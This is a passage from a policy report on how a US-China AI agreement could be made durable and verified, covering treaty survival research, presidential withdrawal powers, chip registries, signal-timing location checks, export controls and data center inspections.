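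Most of the agreements were still in force when the data stopped, so a simple average of their lifespans would be misleading. Nyarko therefore used survival analysis, as Debre and Dijkstra did for international organizations, because it can take account of agreements that have not ended yet. In his main model, the risk that an agreement of age t ends that year is:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βT + controls)

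Here h₀(t) is the baseline risk of an agreement ending at age t, and T is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement. A negative β means treaties are less likely to end. The controls cover the president who signed the agreement, its subject and the partner country. Some versions add the share of Senate seats held by the president's party and whether one party controlled both the White House and Congress. Others add a score for how easily the president could get legislation through the Senate.

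Treaties lasted longer than executive agreements in every version of the model. The "typical" agreement was a defense agreement with Mexico signed under Ronald Reagan, because these were the most common values in the data. The estimated chance of such an agreement ending within the period of observation was 50% for an executive agreement and 15% for a treaty. But only 1% of defense agreements were treaties, so the 15% is mostly an extrapolation from treaties on other subjects.

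The list does not show which executive agreements Congress approved. Earlier studies estimated that presidents made 5–6% of the total on their own authority alone. Nyarko assumed that these were the shortest-lived and removed up to a tenth of the executive agreements, starting with the shortest-lived, but treaties still lasted longer.

Nyarko explains the gap as a signal of commitment. Winning two-thirds of the Senate takes time and concessions, so presidents will seek it only for promises they mean to keep. If so, the gap between treaties and executive agreements should be widest when the Senate is hardest to persuade. In those periods, a treaty's yearly risk of ending was about 27% of an executive agreement's (β = −1.315), compared with about 31% when the Senate was easier to persuade (β = −1.171). The difference is in the predicted direction but small, and Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary.

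### Planned endings and long-lived promises

Many agreements end because the parties planned for them to end. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) objects that Nyarko left out the most important variable, how long the parties meant an agreement to last. The United States made four successive agreements with Taiwan on exports of surplus farm products, changing the goods and amounts each time. Nyarko's method would count these as a series of failures, although the cooperation continued.

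Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements from around the world, 76 of which included the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have an end date and to deal with uncertain conditions, such as crop prices, under which the parties expect to renegotiate. An agreement can also last a long time because it requires little. She argues that the Cold War coffee agreements, which set export quotas for a few years at a time, required more of the United States than the permanent convention against racial discrimination.

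Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, adds that the list does not show why an agreement ended. The other country may have left, or both may have replaced it with something better. START I counts as having ended, even though New START replaced it. A treaty that nobody follows can also stay on the list. New START would have counted as surviving until February 2026, almost six years after the last inspection.

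Swaine also doubts that presidents choose treaties to reassure foreign governments. For both SALT II and the Moscow Treaty of 2002, it was American senators who insisted on a treaty. Russia wanted binding commitments in 2002, but it did not need the Senate's approval to get them.

The finding that treaties stay on the list longer holds up despite these criticisms. Nyarko's controls for subject and country may also account for part of the difference in planned duration, since they compare farm agreements mainly with other farm agreements. But the finding doesn't show that a president could make a particular agreement last longer by sending it to the Senate. Even Nyarko explains the difference by which presidents choose treaties. If committed presidents choose treaties and their commitment keeps the agreements in force, the Senate's vote is more a sign that an agreement will last than a cause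 of its lasting.

### Presidents who left ratified treaties

Barack Obama never submitted the Iran deal to the Senate, where Republican opposition would have defeated it, and Donald Trump left the deal in 2018. Obama also kept the Paris climate agreement from the Senate. Trump left it in his first term, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. Republican opposition probably explains both why Obama avoided a Senate vote and why Trump withdrew, so the form of the two commitments may not be to blame.

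Presidents have also left ratified treaties without asking the Senate. Jimmy Carter left the defense treaty with Taiwan this way, and George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (Nevitt and Patel, 2026, *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*). Members of Congress sued both presidents, but the courts declined to decide the cases. In January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would leave the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved unanimously.

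Both the Paris Agreement and the ratified climate convention require one year's notice of withdrawal, so the Senate's approval of the convention did not make the president wait longer to leave it. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) records that the latest withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, made on January 27, 2025, took effect exactly a year later. The withdrawal from the convention, made on February 27, 2026, takes effect on February 27, 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026).

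In theory, the president's power to withdraw from a treaty has limits. In the mainstream view, as Just Security describes it, a president may leave a treaty if international law permits it and neither a statute nor the Senate's resolution of consent restricts withdrawal. The Senate could therefore approve an AI treaty on condition that no president leaves it without a further vote. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, would require Congress or two-thirds of the Senate to approve every such withdrawal. Chinese law has a similar requirement. But the Justice Department rejected even a waiting period before withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, and the courts might again decline to rule.

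Ratification may matter more for rejoining a treaty. Jean Galbraith, a law professor, argues that the Senate's original consent remains valid after a withdrawal, so a later president could rejoin without a new vote. Nevitt and Patel consider this the most likely and legally sound way to rejoin the climate convention. No president has tried it with that convention, and Congress could block it by canceling the original consent. For a bilateral treaty, it would help only if the other party also wanted to resume.

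### Twenty-four American decisions

Party politics may matter more than legal form. A comparative study applies the method of Lippert's thesis to 24 American decisions on arms control treaties from 1963 to 2021. The United States supported a treaty in 15 cases and withdrew, refused to sign, or signed without ratifying in the other nine.

| Combination of conditions | Usual outcome | Examples |
|---|---|---|
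| Democratic president, treaty seen as reciprocal | Support | New START |
| Democratic president, treaty seen as one-sided | Rejection | SALT II, nuclear test ban |
| Republican president, strong conservative group in the Senate | Rejection or withdrawal | INF and Open Skies exits |
| Republican president during the Cold War, weaker conservative group | Support | SALT I, INF Treaty |

These combinations cover 21 of the 24 decisions. The remaining three are START I, the Moscow Treaty and the exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. All three had the same conditions, yet the United States joined the first two treaties and left the third, so something outside the analysis must explain the difference.

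The study covers the politics of joining treaties better than the politics of leaving them. Only three of the nine negative decisions were exits from treaties in force, and one of those is the unexplained case. Some of the other six, such as the refusal to sign a ban on all nuclear weapons, would probably have been the same under any president. The study also leaves out executive agreements, so it cannot compare them with treaties. Still, every president who left an arms control treaty in this period was a Republican.

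Democratic presidents have had more trouble getting treaties approved. In 33 Senate votes on security treaties between 1948 and 2020, the share of senators voting no was significantly higher under Democrats. Obama won the votes of 13 Republicans for New START only after promising more money to modernize nuclear weapons.

### Votes and speed for an AI agreement

Democrats won the House and will hold the Senate 56 to 44 from January 2027, according to the Associated Press's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so at least 11 Republicans would have to support it even if every Democrat did.

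The Senate might approve a treaty with China. The treaty would come from a Republican president, who could persuade some of his party to support it, and there will be about a sixth fewer Republican senators than before. But Democrats might not want to give Trump a success, and members of both parties might refuse to open American data centers to Chinese inspectors.

| Form | Votes needed from 2027 | Speed | Changing technical rules |
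|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | New START took ten months from signature to entry into force | New Senate vote for major changes, unless the treaty delegates them |
| Agreement that Congress approves afterward | Majorities in both houses | Depends on Congress | New vote, unless the law delegates changes |
| Agreement that Congress authorizes in advance | None once the law has passed | As soon as both governments are ready | President can renegotiate within the law's limits |
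| President's own authority | None | As soon as both governments are ready | President can renegotiate |
| Political commitment | None | Days, as in September 2026 | At any time |

An agreement approved by both houses of Congress would be easier to pass than a treaty. If the Senate keeps its usual requirement of 60 votes to end debate on a bill, a united Democratic party would need four Republicans instead of the 11 needed for a treaty. Congress approved the SALT I limits on offensive missiles this way.

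The quickest forms of agreement suit the least demanding provisions. A political commitment is enough for governments to exchange alerts, but it can't give foreign inspectors legal immunity or give their hosts the authority to let them into private buildings. China has a similar problem, because the Standing Committee would have to ratify the agreement if inspections conflicted with Chinese secrecy laws.

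### Revising the technical annexes

Most treaties put technical details in annexes, and for AI these would need frequent changes. An AI treaty that took as long to conclude as New START could need a new compute threshold soon after it entered into force. New START let its consultative commission change the protocol without a formal amendment, but only if substantive rights and obligations stayed the same. Lowering a threshold from, say, 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP would bring many more training runs under the rules, so it would be a substantive change.

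Koremenos's argument about uncertainty suggests a solution. The 1962 coffee agreement had a limited term because African producers would not accept permanent quotas that favored Brazil and Colombia. Governments renegotiated the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. An AI agreement could keep its inspection rights in a lasting text and put its thresholds in annexes that run for a year or two. Congress could authorize the president in advance to renew the annexes within set limits. Swaine notes that presidents can already renegotiate agreements of this type without going back to Congress. China would also have to delegate the power to make changes, since its law otherwise requires amendments to go through the same procedure as the original agreement.

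Short-term annexes carry a risk that coffee quotas did not. If talks on a new threshold fail, the old one expires and inspectors have nothing to check. The annex could stay in force until the parties agree on a replacement, but then a government that liked the old threshold could refuse to negotiate.

### Binding the companies by statute

Ratifying a treaty does not necessarily create duties for private companies, because many treaties need a separate law before American courts can enforce them. A treaty on AI compute might need such a law, since data center owners would have to install instruments and keep records. The law could also outlast the treaty. Carter ended the defense treaty with Taiwan on his own in 1979, but the law on arms for Taiwan that Congress passed that year still applies.

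For AI, Congress could require large data centers to record their chips, run approved monitoring equipment and report to an American agency, whether or not an agreement with China remained in force. A president who lost interest could not repeal this law alone. Congress would also have a stronger legal claim than it did with Open Skies, because it would be regulating American businesses instead of telling the president how to conduct diplomacy. The president could still appoint officials who enforced the law weakly, and companies would press for repeal if their Chinese competitors no longer faced similar checks.

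A statute could not easily make a president admit Chinese inspectors or send the data to Beijing, but it could require a record of what happened while the inspectors were away. In Iran, inspectors lost track of centrifuge production partly because nobody they trusted was recording it. American records would help returning inspectors only if China could verify that nobody had altered them, so both governments would have to agree on tamper-evident equipment before inspections stopped.

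## Tracking AI chips across the US-China divide

If a law required American data centers to record their chips, the records would begin only when the chips arrived. Tracking chips from the factory would also show which ones never reached the data center that bought them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend concentrating on chips rather than searching for secret data centers. Few companies make advanced chips, so there are few places to start counting. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so a group of modest buildings could replace one large one.

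### Serial numbers and spot checks

A chip registry is a database that lists each chip's serial number, its buyer and where it is installed. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, discusses the idea. The manufacturer would create an entry when a chip left the factory, and owners would update it whenever they sold, moved or scrapped the chip.

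Owners can lie to a registry, so inspectors have to check the entries, but they would not need to see every chip. Suppose, for example, that 1% of the listed chips are missing. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. That chance is almost the same whether the registry lists 100,000 chips or ten million. This check would not reveal chips that a factory left off the registry.

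### Timing a signal from Osaka

Location verification is a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. Satellite positioning is a poor way to do this because the signals often don't get through to equipment inside data centers and are cheap to fake. IAPS prefers to time messages. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip can be no farther away than

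D = 200 × T

where D is the distance in kilometers and T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds.

In one example from IAPS, a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 933 kilometers from Osaka. That rules out Shanghai, which is roughly 1,350 kilometers away. If the company had resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal would have taken 24.24 milliseconds, and the chip could be anywhere within 4,848 kilometers of Osaka, a range that includes both Tokyo and Shanghai. The slow reply would give officials a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that the chip is in China.

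The result depends on the assumed signal speed. Radio and laser links can carry signals at close to 300 kilometers per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum. At that speed, the first limit grows to 1,400 kilometers, just enough to include Shanghai. But IAPS found that under this more cautious assumption, the test would fail to clear many chips that were nearby, perhaps more than half. A landmark in Tokyo would work better.

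The method is also imprecise. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that puts accuracy at 20 miles at best. Either level of accuracy is enough to identify the country in most cases, but not to distinguish two data centers in the same city.

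### Readiness and cost

| Tool | Readiness in late 2026 | Who runs it now | Who could run it under an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Ordinary database technology, but the two countries share no registry | Manufacturers and owners keep their own records | Both governments, each holding a full copy |
| Spot checks | Usable as soon as a host grants access | The US Commerce Department and Nvidia | Inspectors from the other country or an international body |
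| Location verification | In use on some newer chips, but not secure against a determined state | Nvidia and its customers | A joint or neutral operator of the landmarks |

The main technical weakness of location verification is that someone could extract a chip's secret key and have another machine answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect chips to need better protection against tampering before rival states can rely on the method. They consider inspections ready to use now, with inspectors counting the chips and installing cameras to show that none leave.

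Money is not a serious obstacle to verifying where chips are. IAPS thought several dozen landmark servers would be enough to catch smuggling, at a total cost of less than $1 million for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a larger IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Nvidia could add the feature by updating the software built into its chips, without redesigning them.

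### American end-use checks in China

The United States already inspects some buyers of its technology in China. Officials from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, carry out end-use checks to confirm that a buyer exists and is using the goods as promised. Under a 2004 understanding, they need the consent of China's commerce ministry, which arranges the visits and sends staff along.

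These checks stopped for about two years around the pandemic, much as inspections under New START did. In October 2022 BIS introduced a penalty for refusals. If a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would begin adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes buying American goods harder. After another 60 days without a check, the company would face addition to the Entity List, which cuts firms off from most controlled American technology.

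China let checks resume, and in December BIS took 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List. It moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List at the same time because Moscow was still preventing checks. The penalty had a fixed deadline, like the American threat to ban Chinese shares from trading, and a company could avoid it if its government allowed the check. Russian companies were already under heavy sanctions, so Moscow had much less to gain by cooperating.

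Little public information exists on how many checks BIS has made in China since then. The penalty also loses force as Chinese companies buy less from the United States, because a company that buys no American chips has little reason to want a clean record with BIS. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling China the H200, the best chip it could still get a license to send there, and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country.

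### Beijing summons Nvidia

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with American limits on sales to China. The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said that, according to American experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It demanded an explanation and supporting documents.

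Nvidia replied that its chips had no "kill switches" or backdoors. Transformer points out that timing a signal requires neither. The regulator published no evidence of a hidden function, and it had another motive for discouraging purchases, since Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But American researchers had discussed shutdown functions. The IAPS paper says that regulators could one day combine location checks with "region locking", which would disable or slow down a chip that failed the location check. The same paper also stresses that location checks alone would let owners make claims about their chips without invasive monitoring.

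The summons did not settle whether the chips were safe. By late 2026 the dispute mattered less commercially because Nvidia was selling so little in China, but it still matters for verification. Beijing had objected to the idea of tracking even though no law yet required it, and no agreement on offer would have given China something in return.

### From a voluntary tool to a requirement

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make exporters verify that advanced chips stay where American rules allow. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists acceptable methods, including audits at the buyer's site, certification by American companies that control the chips, and timed signals. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement, but the version a House committee passed in March 2026 allows a year.

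In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Owners who know the date of an audit can prepare for it. The criticism is sound, though the Commerce Department could fix the problem in its own rules.

Chipmakers have disagreed about whether the requirement is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it.

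On November 30, Nvidia announced that it will require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that proves the identity and location of chips for BIS audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. It relies on server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date and that only its two newest chip families support the tool's signed reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, describes the announcement as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

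Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion. Just before the hearing, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, Faisal reports. He also approved a bill to ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and another to restrict chipmaking equipment. The final text had not appeared by December 4, so none of the three measures was law yet.

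### Renting chips without moving them

A customer in another country can use a chip remotely while it stays where its owner declared it. Location verification can't detect this use. The Commerce Department addressed it in November 2026 with an interim rule on remote access, which took effect on November 19.

The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for significant computing power at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centers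 that are linked and share workloads count as one.

The rule also adds license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The public can comment until January 19, so the details may still change.

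According to BIS (2026), the National Security Council and the Treasury, which leads the AI talks with China, directed and wrote the rule to restrict China's use of AI chips. The officials who wrote it might one day also negotiate a neutral count of those chips.

Rented chips would also complicate an agreement that limited each country's compute. The parties would have to decide whether chips in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company count toward China's total, Malaysia's or both. To apply such a limit, a registry would need to record who uses the chips as well as where they are. Cloud companies know who their customers are, but many customers would consider that information confidential.

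### Enforcement and verification ask different questions

Washington wants to track chips mainly to keep them from China, so Beijing has no reason to accept a tracking system built for that purpose as a neutral way to verify AI compute. Enforcing export controls and verifying compute also require different systems.

| | Enforcing export controls | Verifying an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is the chip outside China? | Is the chip in the data center that declared it? |
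| Chips covered | American chips sold abroad | Both countries' chips, at home and abroad |
| Landmarks | Outside China | In both countries |
| Who sees the results | The US government | Both governments |

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the three bills, wants tags on "any chip that leaves the United States". A US-China agreement would also have to cover the chips that stay. It would need landmarks close to Chinese data centers, on networks that the Chinese government can control. Adding a delay can make a chip seem farther away, and a compromised landmark can report false times. IAPS cites research in which controlling a third of the landmarks moved a device's estimated location by about 700 kilometers. China would have the same worry about landmarks in the United States.

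Supporters of the Chip Security Act have tried to separate tracking from control in the bill's text. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that the act may not be read as requiring a mechanism that limits a chip's functions. A company could still add such a mechanism, and Congress could require one later. The clause may reassure American manufacturers, but it gives China no lasting guarantee.

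Another approach would leave tracking to the market. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies have good commercial reasons to verify their chips' locations, but argues that a government mandate would make American technology look like an extension of the US government. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence shows how hard it is to keep commercial tracking separate from mandated tracking. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 as a tool for customers and within about a year required some of them to use it, with the records going to American auditors.

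Separate equipment might be easier for both sides to accept. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a second processor, installed beside the AI chip, could report the chip's location. Chinese and American engineers could then examine a small device instead of the whole chip, and neither country would depend on software that the other could update. But the devices would have to be attached to very large numbers of chips already in use, in a way that prevented anyone from moving them to different chips. A low-tech alternative that used only visits and cameras would avoid putting a rival's code in the hardware, but it would require letting the rival's inspectors into the building.

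A neutral operator could run the landmarks and tell each government only whether the declared chips were in place. A good test of neutrality would be whether Washington accepted the same system for chips in American data centers, including those that serve its armed forces. If it refused, Beijing could fairly conclude that the system was still an export control.

Even a neutral system would expose smuggled chips once China declared its stock. The governments could agree to a one-time amnesty, letting owners register chips they already had without penalty. Owners would then report more honestly in the first count. But the amnesty would also reward buyers of smuggled chips and might lead others to expect a second one, so Congress would probably resist it.

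### What Chinese-made chips would change

All the American measures depend on China wanting American chips. BIS can threaten to cut off a company's supplies, and Nvidia can update its software, but neither can do this to a chip that Huawei designs and a Chinese factory makes. According to Transformer, China was reportedly planning in 2025 to triple its AI chip production in 2026. The same article warns that mandatory tracking could push foreign buyers toward Chinese suppliers too, although Chinese chips were then far behind in quality and quantity.

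Export controls and tracking therefore work against each other over time. A ban on Blackwell sales would temporarily slow the growth of China's computing power, but it would also reduce the share of that power that an American registry could cover. In January, the BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) instead allowed some sales to China under conditions, including a cap of half the volume sold to US customers. It also requires Chinese buyers to screen remote users. Such conditions give the United States some information about where the chips go and who uses them, but only while China keeps buying.

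An agreement would have to include a count of chips made at Chinese factories as well as those sold by American suppliers. Chinese manufacturers would need to issue serial numbers, and inspectors would need a way to confirm each factory's output, such as comparing its records with the silicon wafers and memory it bought. China would have good reason to object, because a count of working chips would also reveal how well its factories were coping with export controls on equipment. The United States could use that information to tighten those controls.

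Secret keys would cause a similar problem on both sides. American officials would suspect Huawei of keeping copies that let other machines respond to checks in place of its chips, and Chinese officials could suspect Nvidia of the same. Each country would probably want to watch the keys being created or put its own keys in a separate device.

China's stock of AI chips currently includes legally bought American chips, smuggled American chips and a growing number of Chinese chips. A registry limited to Nvidia's customers would leave out most of what worries American officials, and Chinese officials would still learn almost nothing from it about American data centers.

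### A registry that one side stops updating

A registry can continue to exist without inspectors. If each government held a full copy, neither could take back what it had already declared. But the old entries would quickly become less useful. New START's last declarations stayed useful for several years because warhead numbers change slowly, but if a country's computing power doubled every year, a registry it stopped updating would cover at most half of the total after one year and a quarter after two.

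The existing records would still have some uses if inspectors left. Serial numbers would still identify a registered chip that turned up somewhere else, and satellite analysts could use the list of known sites to decide where to look for new buildings or power lines. Suppliers would still have records of the chips they shipped, although these would be of little use for tracking Chinese-made chips. If inspectors returned, they could start from the last agreed count and compare it with later purchases and factory records.

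Location checks would be less durable, because the owner has to keep the chip connected and let it reply. If thousands of chips stopped replying at once, the other side would know immediately that something had changed, but not whether the owners had moved the chips, switched off the reporting in protest or lost a network connection. If the two governments were still talking, a rule requiring both to explain within a few days why a large number of chips had stopped replying might prevent some false alarms.

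A country that stopped sharing updates would also have to expect the other to stop. The United States withheld its New START data after Russia did, and would probably do the same with chips. Even then, each country could keep its own records under domestic law. It could send the other a digital fingerprint of each month's entries to show later that it had not rewritten them. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the chips, but any later change to the records would produce a different one. Because a matching fingerprint would not show that the entries were originally true, inspectors would still have to check a sample against the chips.

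## Data center inspections and what remains when access stops

A registry can show that a building holds 100,000 AI chips, but not whether they are running a model for customers or training a new one. To check compliance with a limit on training, inspectors need evidence of what the chips did, and most of it is inside the data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing a country declares took place as described and followed the rules. They also have to confirm that the country left out no large computations, whether at a known data center or a hidden one.

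### From the building to the training run

The largest sites are the easiest to find. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measure sites in H100s, a unit named after an Nvidia chip that does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. They judge that a site with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

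None of this searching needs the host's help. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests adding a public database modeled on an IAEA database. The agency's software collects news, company announcements and scientific papers twice a day, and analysts check the entries by hand. Researchers could build a version for AI without permission from any government or company.

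Counting the chips requires a declaration and a visit. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, each country would have 120 days to list every cluster larger than 16 H100s and would update the list every 90 days. It would announce transfers 14 days ahead and keep broken chips on the list until officials certified their destruction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as "currently deployable", but they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

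To account for the chips' use, inspectors would compare the work a site did with the work its owner declared. If power readings suggested that a data center did 90 units of work in a month, but the declared jobs added up to 60, the owner would have to explain the other 30. Estimating how much power a given job should use is the difficult part, and Baker and colleagues list it among the open research problems. Scher and colleagues also mention a cruder method based on the cables between chips. With the techniques of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so slow cables would make a site unsuitable for large training runs.

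Confirming exactly what the chips ran is the most demanding step. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft posted for criticism, proposes a way to do it without revealing secrets to the other country. Small devices on the data center's network cables turn the traffic into digital fingerprints. The other country receives only the fingerprints, while the host stores the traffic. Later, the other country picks fingerprints at random, and the host must feed the matching traffic into a sealed group of computers. These computers confirm the match, rerun the work and report only the answer to a question agreed in advance, such as whether an approved model produced the traffic.

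As with spot checks of a chip registry, random sampling keeps the workload manageable even at very large sites. If 3,000 random checks find no violations, the other country can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the work broke the rules. Cryptographic proofs could eventually replace the reruns. By the draft's estimate, 100 chips set aside in a fleet of 200,000 could generate proofs for enough requests each day to rule out a violation rate above 0.028%. That figure is for a small model, and each proof for a model 100 times larger would take about ten times as much computation.

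The method is better suited to running finished models than to training them. In the comments on the post, a critic objected that rerunning work exactly is very hard if any part of the software behaves irregularly. The author replied that common software for running models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The critic accepted this for finished models but not for training, and the author suggests auditing models after training until better methods are ready. Under an agreement that limits training, inspectors would then often discover a violation only after the model existed.

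### How ready the designs are

*Verification for International AI Governance*, published in July 2025 by an Oxford-led team including Harack and Trager, presents the most cautious of the main designs. It assumes that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that armed forces will use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover. Even so, the team expects rules on data center computing to become verifiable. Their plan needs special-purpose devices in data centers and a jointly checked data center that can test secret models and release only the results.

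| Design | Main methods | Stated readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues, July 2025 | Special-purpose devices and a jointly checked data center | Not verifiable now, but verifiable after five years of serious effort |
| Baker and colleagues, July 2025 | Chip features, network devices, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Methods based on people need little preparation; the technical ones need substantial research |
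| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Inspectors permanently on site, cameras, power and network measurements | Inspectors now; secure chips in two to five years |
| *A system overview*, 2026 | Fingerprints of network traffic and random audits | Meant for installation within weeks or months from existing parts, but still a working draft |

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would start before better verification technology is ready. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for each run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Owners would have to switch off their chips if the available methods could not show that the chips were being used within the rules. This would be much more intrusive than New START's short visits or the stationing of resident inspectors outside the missile plant at Votkinsk.

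Expert estimates for developing the hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (June 2025). Engineers have since begun to test parts of it. Amodo is building a pilot that reruns work on one rack of Nvidia chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo sells hardware engineering and has an interest in the field's growth, and its pilot is far smaller than a data center with 100,000 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, has a government-funded team attacking its equipment and publishing the results, including failures.

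The reports that appear to agree that verification is achievable also share many contributors. Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage helped write the Oxford report, and Brundage co-wrote the paper by Baker and colleagues. Mauricio Baker, Brundage, Ben Harack, Scher and Robert Trager all took part in the expert meeting behind the UN brief. The working draft thanks Scher and Baker for feedback. These are many of the people who know the subject best, but because of this overlap their reports are not separate confirmations.

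### Daley's feedback loop

Even if the instruments work, they could make an agreement harder to reach by revealing too much about the host. Daley considers a modest agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Both could still train whatever they liked, but neither would be taken by surprise. To check a declaration, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. Over time, harmless-looking totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps in the series could reveal how reliable its computers are. The host would also have to consider what someone with better AI might learn from the same records years later.

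Daley argues that this fear starts a loop. The host holds back data, which leaves the other side less sure that the host is complying. Opponents of the agreement point to the doubt and demand stronger proof. That requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the host's fear of spying. Better analysis does not necessarily break the loop, because software that is better at spotting a forbidden training run is also better at inferring secrets. In the earlier invented example, a new instrument can both reduce the loss from undetected cheating and raise k, the harm from exposure.

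Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else it picks up, and the host should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state. He also wants experts to test possible ways of cheating before a treaty debate, using agreed assumptions and reporting the margin of error. Politicians could still reject the remaining risk, but would find it harder to present every imaginable trick as proof that verification is hopeless. Finally, he wants joint or parallel tests in short cycles, because the seismologists who prepared the nuclear test ban took two decades.

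The loop is only an argument, and New START is some evidence against it. American and Russian inspectors accepted covers over the warheads they counted, and for nine years neither government escalated its demands for access enough to stop the visits. But judging what a data center did involves many more measurements than counting warheads, which gives a simple answer.

A break in access would probably make the loop worse, because inspectors who return have to ask for more than they had before to learn what happened while they were away. The IAEA faces this problem in Iran, where new inspections alone cannot restore the lost record of centrifuge production.

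### One week, six months and two years

Suppose a country expels all inspectors and disconnects every instrument on the same day, while the other side's satellites and spies keep working. The table gives a rough estimate of what the other side would still know.

| Question | After one week | After six months | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the large sites? | Nearly all declared sites | Declared sites and most large construction projects | Most large sites, but not always their purpose |
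| How many chips are there? | The last count, almost unchanged | The last count plus estimates of deliveries and factory output | A wide range; the last count might cover only a quarter |
| How busy are the chips? | Rough signs from power use and heat | The same | The same, at known sites only |
| What are they running? | Records up to the expulsion | Only what spies, defectors and released models reveal | The same, with the old records of little use |

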